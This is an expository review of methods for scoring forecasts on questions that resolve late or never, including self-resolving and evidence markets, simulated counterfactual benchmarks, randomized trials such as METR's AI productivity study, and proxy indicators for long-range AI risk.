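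The truth serum's second question can help when the majority is wrong but some people know the right answer. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, and an organizer who picks the surprisingly common answer gets it right. Prelec and colleagues (2017) found that this method beat majority voting and confidence-weighted voting in several domains, although Lehmann notes that neither is a strong benchmark and that later studies gave mixed results. The method relies on some people knowing both the right answer and the popular mistake. If everybody believed the capital was Philadelphia, "yes" would be as common as predicted, and the organizer would have no reason to doubt it.

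## Can a prediction market settle on its own final forecast?

A self-resolving market is a prediction market that pays traders according to its own later forecast instead of an outside event. In the simplest version, each contract pays the closing price. If a market on whether the licensing law would have prevented the incident closes at 70%, each contract pays 70 cents, and nobody has to find out what the law would have done.

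A trader with enough money can exploit this rule by choosing the closing price. Suppose the price is 20 cents, which matches the evidence, and an automated market maker sells contracts at a price that rises as people buy. With a typical pricing formula, a trader might pay $208 for 358 contracts and push the price to 90 cents. If trading then closes, the contracts pay $323, for a profit of $115. If the market instead settled on the true outcome, the contracts would pay $72 on average, an expected loss of $136.

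In an ordinary market, a trader who knew that 90 cents was too high could sell and wait for the outcome, but in a market that settles on its own final price, selling is profitable only if the price falls before the close. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, raises this objection to the self-settling markets proposed in the 2007 book *Predictocracy*.

### Taking the question at face value

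Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, propose hiding the closing time, so that a trader who pushes the price up risks having others push it back down. But this doesn't tie the price to the truth, because traders still need only predict one another. Keynes compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

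Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams expect traders to answer the question anyway. Traders need something they can all see to coordinate on, and the question itself is the only thing sure to be salient to everyone. They call this the "face value" hypothesis, and point out that stock traders also profit from other people's future prices yet mostly pay attention to how companies are doing. Lehmann is less optimistic and calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. The stock market comparison seems weak, since a share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits, while these contracts give a claim only on the closing price.

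In July 2017, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested the idea on six people, four students in England and two professionals in Australia. In each of ten rounds, participants forecast the chance of drawing a black ball from a virtual urn. The researchers randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market, which paid according to the urn's true contents, and three to a self-resolving one. Traders saw the result of a random draw every minute, and trading stopped at an undisclosed moment one to two minutes after the fifth draw.

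The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all of the gap comes from the ninth round, when 28% of the balls were black and the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the error is 0.013 for the self-resolving markets and 0.014 for the ordinary ones. The ordinary market was closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds. The researchers say the sample is too small for statistical conclusions. Two of the six participants couldn't clearly explain afterwards how the payments differed. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability, which may have led people to take the question at face value.

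In a follow-up, *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) again compared self-resolving markets with otherwise identical conventional ones. Prices in matched pairs moved together significantly more than prices in randomly chosen pairs, and the two types of market were on average "practically equivalent" in accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the 2018 experiment had to use questions with known answers. Its urns also made the face value hypothesis easy to satisfy, because traders had little to go on except the draws and no reason to want a particular price. Traders in a market on AI risk would have other obvious points to coordinate on, such as a famous survey result, and some would care about the price for political or commercial reasons. The 2018 paper leaves manipulation to later research, but warns that the convention of taking the question at face value might collapse at the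 slightest sign of manipulation.

Lehmann mentions a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. Its organizers paid traders based on the final prices because the replications took too long. The market's accuracy doesn't support self-resolving markets either, because the traders had expected to be paid based on the replication results.

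### Paying by the last forecaster

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the closing price with a forecast from someone who has seen more evidence. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds their own evidence and reports a probability once. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability α. The market pays the last *k* forecasters a flat fee and pays everyone before them for moving the forecast toward the final one.

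If the previous forecast was *p*, a forecaster reports *q*, and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

This is the logarithmic score commonly used in prediction markets, averaged as if the event had happened with probability *r*. Traders have the same incentives if they instead buy and sell contracts that pay *r* dollars each.

This example uses the experts from the previous section, whose batches of records look favorable with probability 0.8 if the claim about the licensing law is true and 0.3 if it is false. The market starts at 50%, happens to stop after five reports, and pays $100 times the formula. To keep the example short, only the last two get the flat fee.

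| Expert | Evidence | Forecast | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favorable | 72.7% | $31 |
| 2 | Unfavorable | 43.2% | −$44 |
| 3 | Favorable | 67.0% | $37 |
| 4 | Favorable | 84.4% | Flat fee |
| 5 | Favorable | 93.5% | Flat fee |

Expert 2 reported honestly but lost money because the other batches pointed the other way. When making the forecast, though, this expert could expect to gain $19 on average.

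### Why the last forecaster can stand in for the truth

That expected gain depends on honest forecasters expecting a better-informed person to agree with them on average. Someone who thinks the probability is 43% should expect the later forecast to average 43%, because if they expected it to average 60%, they would already have reason to say 60%. The final forecaster knows everything the earlier forecasts revealed and a little more, so predicting the final forecast should give the same number as answering the question.

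This also avoids the main fault of reciprocal scoring, where forecasters hide private evidence because the other team doesn't have it. Here the final forecaster sees each report and can take the evidence behind it into account. But that lets a forecaster mislead the person who determines the payment. In an example from the paper, the market is at 50% and a forecaster's weak evidence lowers the probability to 49%. Other evidence could have raised it to 99%, and the next forecaster, who determines the payment, knows almost nothing new. At the stakes above, honestly reporting 49% earns about two cents, while falsely reporting 99% earns about $64 because the next forecaster believes and repeats it.

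The remedy is to gather enough new evidence after the lie and before the final forecast. Suppose the licensing market is at 90% and an expert finds favorable records. The expert earns $2.53 on average by honestly reporting 96%. Falsely claiming unfavorable records would move the forecast to 72%. The expert would earn an average of $6.01 from this lie if the next expert's forecast settles the market, but only $1.42 if two more experts report and the second one's forecast settles it, because their evidence will probably bring the forecast back up.

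Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if *k* is large enough, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly, as long as everyone else does too. With this evidence, their formula guarantees this for any starting forecast when at least 12 more experts report before the market settles. The paper suggests setting α, the probability that the market stops after each report, to 1/(*T* + *k*), where *T* is roughly the number of forecasters the organizer wants to score. For 20 scored forecasters, α would be 1/32, and each person would have a 32% chance of being among the last 12 and getting the flat fee.

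### The assumptions on a contested question

Like most peer-prediction rules, this design needs forecasters to have a common prior, in this case so that they can work out the evidence behind each forecast. They must also reason perfectly from their own evidence and know that everyone else does. People who disagree about AI risk often don't share a prior. Suppose someone believes the risk of a catastrophe is 40% and thinks that, whatever anyone reports earlier, the final forecaster is equally likely to be a fellow pessimist who says 40% or a skeptic who says 5%. The best-paying report is then 22.5%, even though none of them believes that figure.

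**Independent evidence.** Once the true answer is known, one forecaster's evidence must not help predict another's. AI forecasters read many of the same papers and test results, so this condition fails too, and the market can count the same evidence several times. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the usual proof that forecasters will be honest in ordinary prediction markets needs the same assumption. But those markets eventually resolve to an actual outcome, which penalizes double counting.

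If forecasters are informed, the independence assumption also implies that a large enough group would together know the answer almost for certain, just as enough draws from an urn reveal its contents. That is implausible for a question about the year 2100. Evidence about the future of AI mostly concerns hidden factors, such as how hard a system will be to control, and chance may decide the rest. Forecasters might still do best by being honest in such cases, since later evidence about the hidden factors would reduce the effect of a lie, but the proof doesn't cover these cases.

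Everyone must bring at least a minimum amount of new evidence, and nobody's evidence may be overwhelmingly strong. If later experts have much weaker evidence, which looks favorable with probability 0.55 when the claim is true and 0.45 when it is false, the number of them that the formula gives as sufficient to guarantee honesty from an expert with the original, stronger evidence rises from 12 to 324. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a panel on AI risk could easily include dozens of people who have read only what everyone else has read and so bring no new evidence. It could also include an engineer with conclusive unpublished test results, which would break the upper limit.

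The model assumes that forecasters already have the evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues leave modeling the effort of gathering it to future work, although motivating people to do research is one of the main reasons to pay them. *Carroll Mechanisms* also warns that traders must not care about the outcome and that the last trader is extremely powerful. People who work for AI companies, or campaign against them, plainly care about a market's forecasts on regulation.

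### Manipulators and colluders

The newer design makes manipulation harder. In the closing-price market, the trader who pushed the price from 20% to 90% made $115. In the newer one, with the same stakes and the settings above, the same trader would have a 68% chance of being scored. If later forecasters ignore the false report and the final forecast returns to 20%, a trader who is scored loses $136, so the expected loss is about $93, not counting the flat fee.

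*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* estimates that if *M* of *N* traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them determines the payments is *M*/*N*. The post calls this an important improvement, though still some cause for concern. With 5 manipulators among 50 traders, the chance is 10%. The risk of manipulation can also change what honest traders report. Someone who believes 20%, and expects a 10% chance that the last forecaster will be a manipulator who reports 99%, does best to report about 28%.

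The estimate also leaves out manipulators who report earlier. In the equilibrium that Srinivasan and colleagues analyze, forecasters believe any earlier report that could have come from real evidence, so a plausible lie keeps influencing the forecast until new evidence outweighs it. If people can join under several names, they can easily raise *M*. An organizer could reserve the last *k* places for trusted people, as the paper suggests, or average several final forecasts to limit any one person's influence. But an organizer who has that many trusted experts has much less need for the market.

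As in other peer-prediction schemes, forecasters can also collude by all giving the same report whatever their evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this pays only the first forecaster, who moves the market to the agreed number. That makes collusion unattractive to individuals, but a group can share the first forecaster's winnings. In a market that starts at 50%, agreeing on 99% earns the group $64 at the stakes above. Even a group with perfect knowledge could earn at most $69.

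Scoring everyone against a single final forecast prevents forecasters from exploiting the payment formula. The organizer could pay people sooner by scoring each forecast against the one made a fixed number of places later, instead of waiting for the market to stop. But if that number is even, forecasters can alternate between 0% and 100%. Each forecast then completely reverses the previous one and exactly matches the one it is scored against, so the formula gives everyone an infinite reward.

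A small chance of outside settlement would help with all of these problems. According to the blog post, it is reasonable to assume honest forecasting if the truth might eventually settle the market, but less so if it certainly won't. The post describes the design as most useful when later forecasters will know more, as with a question in 2020 about whether COVID came from a laboratory. A market on whether AI will destroy humanity could reward people for anticipating gradual discoveries about the risk. But it would be biased against scenarios in which AI kills everyone before traders learn anything new, because no final forecast would reflect them.

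### Settling on evidence

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, object that a price doesn't show the reasons behind it, and propose paying people for evidence as well as forecasts. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at some task. Traders submit test questions with correct answers, and a question supports every model that answers it correctly. Once the market has accepted a set number of questions, *K*, it calculates the share each model answered correctly and draws the winner at random, with better chances for models with higher shares.

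The payment rule is a logarithmic score whose stakes shrink as good evidence accumulates. A trader whose contribution changes the stakes from β₁ to β₂ and moves the winner's probability from *p* to *q* is paid β₂ ln *q* − β₁ ln *p*. Someone who submits evidence without changing the forecast earns (β₁ − β₂) ln(1/*p*), which is never negative. If a good test question lowers the stakes from $100 to $95 when two models are at 50% each, the trader earns $3.47. At 95% to 5%, the same contribution would earn about $1 on average, so evidence pays most when the market is most uncertain.

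Because the evidence decides the winner, traders may want to withhold questions that hurt the model they have bet on. Hossain and colleagues limit this by making the final draw more random. Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions correctly, model B answers 50%, and one trader holds a tenth of all the questions. If this trader must not be able to change A's chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points, their formula makes the draw so random that A wins only 57% of the time. If the limit is half a point, A wins 50.7% of the time. The price then reveals little about which model is better. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organizer can ignore the draw and read the answer directly from the evidence. The organizer would then be relying on the evidence, and the price would mostly be a way of paying for it.

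Traders might also submit false or irrelevant evidence. Hossain and colleagues reject peer prediction as a check because the people checking may have bets of their own. They use a language model to decide what to accept instead. Anyone who disagrees can put up money and argue the case, but loses the money if the model doesn't change its decision. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a central point of failure.

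This design suits test questions because each one gives a clear result and it makes sense to count them. It suits evidence about the licensing law less well, because the final tally gives every accepted item equal weight. Twenty weak studies would outweigh one excellent study, and the tally would partly depend on which studies people had chosen to run.

Osipov and Osipov also want the evidence to be public, but let traders weigh it themselves. They combine a play-money market with a chat and draw the result at random, using the final price as the probability. They argue that the market can reach an equilibrium in which people share their evidence in the chat and trade as if the truth would settle the market. In an earlier experiment they cite, traders tried to work out the order in which three genes activate one another. When each trader's evidence was private and the others could see only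 prices, the market failed to combine it in half the cases. When all the evidence was public, the final price matched what the evidence implied every time. That experiment supports sharing evidence, but it doesn't show that people will share it voluntarily in a self-resolving market. Both 2026 proposals are theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important remaining work on their own design is to test it empirically.

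## Can simulations and experiments supply the missing answers?

A researcher can't rerun last year with the licensing law in force, but can copy a saved computer game, change one thing, play on, and see what difference the change made. The researcher can then score people's forecasts against that outcome instead of against other people's opinions. Randomized trials do something similar in the real world, because the control group shows what would have happened, on average, to the treated group without the treatment.

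Simulations and experiments can show which people, language models or procedures are good at counterfactual questions, but neither method answers the question about the licensing law. A sponsor could then put that question to the best of them, provided their skill carries over to it.

### Altered histories in computer games

IARPA's FOCUS program dealt with how history might have differed. After an intelligence failure, reviewers often conclude that analysts would have avoided it if they had, for example, considered more hypotheses. Such conclusions can become standard practice, but according to IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017), there was little research on how accurate they are. IARPA therefore had hundreds of people forecast outcomes in complex simulations.

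One of these was the strategy game Civilization V. Tetlock, whose team took part, describes the rules in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, a 2019 interview. Computer-controlled civilizations played while the forecasters watched. The forecasters saw the whole board and the full history, then estimated how things would have gone if, for example, something had been different at turn 100. They could look for correlations in the history, but they weren't allowed to use machine learning or run altered games themselves. They also didn't know how much randomness the game contained. The aim was to leave them about as ignorant as an analyst reviewing past policy toward Iran.

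Tetlock was surprised that some people who knew the game very well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that good players may sense which move is best without much feel for the moves they would never consider. If so, practical experience of a field may help less with counterfactual questions than it seems to, since these questions often concern options that nobody took.

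IARPA credits FOCUS with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its public summary gives no accuracy figures. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports some results from an IARPA-funded competition that was very probably part of the program. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about altered versions of a simulated game. Each member listed at least five causes of the outcome and made a forecast, then discussed it with the others and revised it.

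Widmer and colleagues tested ten ways of combining the team members' answers against a plain average. The best method included everyone's first forecast as well as their final one, and lowered the error by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about factual outcomes raised the error by 0.0019, so factual accuracy did not help identify the best counterfactual forecasters. All of these differences are small, though, and with ten methods compared, chance may explain some of the ranking.

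Another FOCUS team developed a five-stage procedure that pushes analysts to consider several ways events could unfold. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* presents the procedure as flexible because the team built five versions for five sets of challenges. For the same reason, this work is weak evidence that any one fixed procedure carries over from one simulated world to another.

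A separate program called Ground Truth tested professional researchers on four simulated societies, including one about disaster response and one about urban life. Two teams collected data, ran experiments, and then tried to explain each society, predict its future and recommend policies. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 4% and 75% of a team's predictions fell within the acceptable range, depending on the simulation and the round. The teams never found more than 27% of the true causal links.

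Naugle and colleagues found some evidence that understanding the causes improved performance, but no evidence that having more data did. With so few teams and simulations, they had little statistical power to detect either effect.

In one round of the urban-life simulation, a team got 4% of its predictions right, yet all of its policy recommendations were acceptable. The two tests used different questions and standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, choosing a good policy can be easier than predicting its result, because it may only require knowing which option is better.

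### Forking a saved game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It uses Freeciv, an open-source relative of the Civilization games, and freezes each game at turn 60. The forecaster gets a report of about 300 lines, with tables, a list of events and six maps. In one game, a civilization called Komi has 19 cities, and the forecaster might have to predict whether Komi will have more than 25 at turn 240. The researchers then continue the game to find the answer.

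The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, drawn from 11 games, with outcomes 30 to 210 turns ahead. Forecasters give five percentiles for each quantity. Another 727 questions cover only facts already in the report. The nine models in the main comparison answered these almost perfectly, so their forecasting errors don't come from misreading the tables.

Most of the questions are ordinary forecasts, or P(Y). For an interventional question, P(Y|do X), the researchers copy the saved game, edit the copy and play it on. So far they have either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. The gold would almost triple Komi's funds. Because the researchers impose the change themselves, it isn't evidence about the state of the game, unlike the licensing law in a conditional market. They also plan to estimate P(Y|X) from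 games in which the same change happens naturally. Comparing that estimate with P(Y|do X) would directly measure the confounding.

Lee and colleagues found that all nine models' forecasts moved closer to what happened in the altered game after the models were told about the intervention. The average gain was between 0.029 and 0.057 for the change of government and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the extra gold. The revisions were useful, but they don't show that the models understood the causes. A model told about the extra gold could improve its treasury forecast just by raising it. A model whose original forecasts were too extreme could also improve by becoming less confident.

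A control experiment tested whether the conditional wording alone changed the scores. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine models, had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. With the real change of government, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the wording alone doesn't explain the response. The gains are consistent with this result because they compare a revised forecast with an unrevised one in the same altered game, and the revised forecast can be better but still poor.

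The ordinary questions were hard too. Across all horizons, the nine models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so some did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. In a small pilot, ten people answered 24 questions about quantities. Their combined forecasts scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. This provides no evidence that people can do the task, but the pilot is far too small to rule it out.

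### One rerun is a noisy answer

A fork produces an outcome for each branch, but chance affects both outcomes. Suppose a war breaks out in 30% of continuations if nothing changes and in 40% if the government becomes a republic. If the researchers run each branch once, with independent luck, there is a 28% chance of a war only in the republic branch and an 18% chance of a war only in the unchanged branch. In the remaining 54% of cases, either both branches have a war or neither does. With a thousand runs of each, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

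Lee and colleagues suggest, for future work, playing the same starting position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against the share of runs in which the event happened. In the example, someone who correctly says 40% has an expected Brier loss of 0.24 from a single run, and someone who says 60% has an expected loss of 0.28. When forecasts are scored against the frequency over many runs, the first person's loss is almost zero and the second's is about 0.04. The difference between the forecasters is the same, but using many runs removes most of the noise that hides it in a small set of questions.

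The forked games also test a slightly different skill from the one needed to judge past policies. A model sees nothing after turn 60, so it answers "what would happen if...?" rather than "what would have happened if...?". *What would have happened?* separates the two questions with video clips of billiard balls. People judged either whether ball B would go through a gate if ball A weren't there, or whether it would have gone through if ball A hadn't been there. The answers could differ in clips where a block in front of the gate moved.

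A regulator asking about last year's licensing vote has the benefit of hindsight, because a year of real events has since shown how dangerous AI systems were. FOCUS tested forecasts made with this kind of hindsight, since its forecasters saw how the original game went.

### Does skill in a game carry over?

Tetlock sees three similarities between Civilization V and real history: many causes interact through feedback loops, some steps are hard to reverse, and chance matters. These similarities make it plausible that forecasting skill in the game carries over to real history, but they don't test whether it does. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), Tetlock describes a plan for linking skill in the simulation to real questions.

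The plan relies on the connection between people's beliefs about the past and their forecasts about the future. Someone who thinks Russia would have been just as hostile if NATO had never admitted the Baltic states probably also has views about how Russia will react to future sanctions or arms sales. Some of those forecasts will resolve. If people with one belief about the past consistently make better conditional forecasts, that belief becomes more plausible. Tetlock also expects better counterfactual reasoners to be less divided along ideological lines.

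Both checks are indirect. A hawk might be right about Russia today because Russia has changed since 2004, and people can agree because they share a mistake.

*ForecastBench-Sim* offers a more direct comparison, though only for language models. Across 30 models, scores on its yes-or-no questions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on real-world forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead, 0.17 for 150 turns and 0.48 for 210 turns. If the relationship is roughly linear, a sponsor who picked the top tenth of models by game score would get models about three quarters of a standard deviation better than average at real forecasting, which is useful but much smaller than their lead in the game.

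The correlation covers only ordinary forecasts, so it can't show that skill at *interventional* questions carries over. It may also reflect general ability, since the game scores correlate about equally well (0.48) with an index of the models' overall capability. The researchers describe the interventions as demonstrations and warn that Freeciv is simplified, with fixed rules and rule-based opponents. A forecaster who does well on games with such opponents may do worse when people adapt, as AI developers would to a licensing law.

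One weakness that showed up in the game does appear in real data. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, looked at forecasts of quantities, scored with a rule equivalent to adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold. At short horizons in Freeciv, more capable models forecast better. At the longest horizon, they forecast worse. The researchers then looked for the same pattern elsewhere:

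| Forecasts | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth, then a crash | +0.61 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |

The problem arises when growth is accelerating but may suddenly stop. More capable models detect the acceleration and raise their high-end estimates to match, so they miss by more when growth stops. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them. It still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling models what the data represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

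Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID, housing and hyperinflation series because a break had occurred in them, which makes the failure easier to find. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 state-seasons that the researchers hadn't selected for severity. A simulation can therefore reveal an error that also matters in the real world. But when Merrill and colleagues scored yes-or-no questions about Freeciv, the more capable of these same models looked better. A sponsor choosing a forecaster for a question about runaway growth could therefore pick a worse one by using the wrong kind of test question.

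Training people in a simulated world may also be less useful than testing them there. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock says forecasting training transfers modestly between subjects and recommends practicing on questions close to the ones that matter. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that a method that works in an IARPA tournament may not work as well in an intelligence agency, and calls for separate trials there.

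Real history can give forecasters some closer practice. *Predicting The Past* (2026) discusses "retrodiction" tournaments, in which people make predictions about the past that new evidence, such as declassified documents, can settle. For example, before the Soviet archives opened, forecasters could have predicted what the documents would show about why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. The answer wouldn't have settled what he would have done if Kennedy had been firmer, but it would have tested the assumptions behind a forecast about that.

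### What a control group can answer

A randomized trial, like the coin flips in fifty states, can be used to score a forecast of the average effect but not a forecast about one particular case. Suppose a coin decides which programming tasks get AI tools, and those tasks take 20 minutes longer on average than the others. That could mean that AI added 20 minutes to every task, or that it added 60 minutes to half and saved 20 minutes on the rest.

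METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial in early 2025. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks actually took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

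After doing about 15 tasks each, some with AI and some without, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down. Experiencing both conditions had hardly changed their estimate of AI's effect. This is a strong reason for caution about people's judgments of policy counterfactuals, where they have experienced only one condition.

The result applied to those programmers, those projects and the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August, and by February 2026 it estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without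 it. The trial was therefore losing the tasks where AI was likely to help most, and random assignment can't correct for people and tasks that never enter a trial.

A trial in the summer of 2025 also tested a small part of the question about releasing an AI model without safeguards. A group called Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory biology tasks with either language models or only ordinary internet resources. About four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the trial is evidence against a large benefit on the full sequence but doesn't rule out a modest one. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

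The trial's result is relevant to the regulator's question but doesn't answer it. A public release reaches millions of people, who can keep trying for years and learn from one another, while the trial gave some 75 people access for one summer. The regulator is also worried about very rare successes, and a trial of this size could easily miss an increase from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. Newer models may also help more. Someone who forecast the trial's result correctly would have shown some understanding of how novices use such models, but could still be wrong about a release.

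### How well people predict trials

Forecasts of trial results are a good test of causal judgment because a trial settles P(Y|do X) for the people in it. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how much effort online workers would put into a simple task under 15 payment or encouragement schemes. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate. This favors combining many forecasts over relying on the most eminent expert, at least for small experiments on familiar kinds of incentive.

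A much larger trial, published in 2021, was harder to predict. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programs meant to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which programs would work best.

About 45% of the programs significantly increased gym visits during the four weeks they ran, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterward. A forecaster who predicted the four-week results perfectly but assumed the effects would last would have been wrong about most of the successful programs.

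## Can questions that resolve soon stand in for the one that does not?

A proxy indicator is a question that resolves soon and that people treat as evidence about one that doesn't. Forecasters can be scored on it, and everyone else can revise their views when it resolves. Some proxies are easier to check than others. Researchers could find out which gym programs had lasting effects by continuing to count visits, but nobody can check so easily whether a test of AI systems in 2030 is a good guide to whether AI will have caused a catastrophe by 2100. Forecasters still use such tests because they have nothing better.

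### What an indicator is worth

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. The proposed indicator is whether, by 2030, a testing group will find that an AI system can copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. The forecaster gives that finding a 20% chance and, if it occurred, would raise the catastrophe forecast to 12%.

Those three numbers determine the chance of catastrophe if the indicator doesn't happen. Cases where the indicator happens and a catastrophe follows make up 0.2 × 12% = 2.4 percentage points of the original 5%. The other 2.6 points must come from the 80% of cases where the indicator doesn't happen, so the chance of catastrophe in those cases is 2.6% / 0.8 = 3.25%. A forecaster whose estimate wouldn't fall below 5% after a "no" has contradicted one of the earlier answers.

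The value of information is how much learning the answer should improve the forecast. It can be measured against an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. At 5%, the variance of the outcome is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is also the Brier loss an honest forecaster expects. The oracle would reduce this to zero, while learning the indicator's answer reduces it to 0.2 × 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.0325 × 0.9675 = 0.04628 on average. The indicator is worth about 2.6% as much as the oracle. If it had only a 1% chance of happening and would still raise the forecast to 12%, it would be worth 0.1% as much, because it would almost certainly not happen, and learning that would barely change the forecast.

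The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger and Tetlock study long-range forecasts, uses logarithms instead of squares. If the answer moves a probability from *p* to *q*, the gain is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

The institute averages this over "yes" and "no", weighted by their probabilities, and divides by the oracle's average gain, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). In the example, this gives 0.0105 / 0.1985, or 5.3%, about twice the figure from the variance.

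The two measures differ most when the risk is small. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, prefer the logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On that measure, the first change counts for 4.9% of what an oracle would provide and the second for 0.8%. The variance measure reverses the order, with 0.1% for the first change and 0.7% for the second.

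### Asking experts for better questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for good indicators by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Participants first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. They then named plausible events that would change this probability a lot, usually one for each of three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, in which each event is a fork and each path ends in an updated probability of extinction.

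The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each to help the researchers choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent longer estimating how likely each shortlisted event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. In total, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

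Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but chance could more easily explain that result (p = .10).

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the interview questions. Platform users mostly pick questions that interest them, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, and aren't trying to learn about extinction. The interview questions had also been filtered, partly using quick ratings from the same eight superforecasters. To check the filter, the researchers included a 2030 question drawn at random from those that had done badly, on whether AI systems would be buying goods and services by themselves. Its value was 0.02% of an oracle's, lower than that of seven of the ten platform questions. So interviews followed by filtering seem to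 produce better questions than selecting by popularity, but a typical unfiltered interview question might be no better than a popular one.

The best 2030 question was whether AI systems would be keeping a substantial number of people from voting, traveling or using their money. It was worth 3.6% of an oracle on average, mostly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question was worth 25% of an oracle for that forecaster (only 5% if the researchers had used variances) and about 0.5% on average for the other seven.

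No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, but the difference between the two sets is more robust. Without that one answer, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall from 1.2% to about 0.8%, still well above the platform questions' 0.1%.

Eleven experts also rated random subsets of the questions. By their ratings, questions resolving in 2040 or later were worth 5.9% as much as an oracle on average, compared with 0.6% for those resolving in 2030 (p = .043). Their top question, worth 14.7%, was whether the world would still lack a highly capable AI system with good signs of safety in 2070. An organizer who wants to score people soon may therefore have to use much less informative questions. The superforecasters, however, saw little difference between early and late questions.

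Several weak indicators can add up to a strong one. Seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of outcomes on four leading questions. They would multiply their estimate of the risk by about 11 if all four events happened, and by 0.3 if none did. But two of them had roughly quadrupled their starting estimates between the main survey and this exercise. Only two of the 15 questions in the main ratings would have raised the average superforecaster's estimate by that much.

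### Two camps looking for a common test

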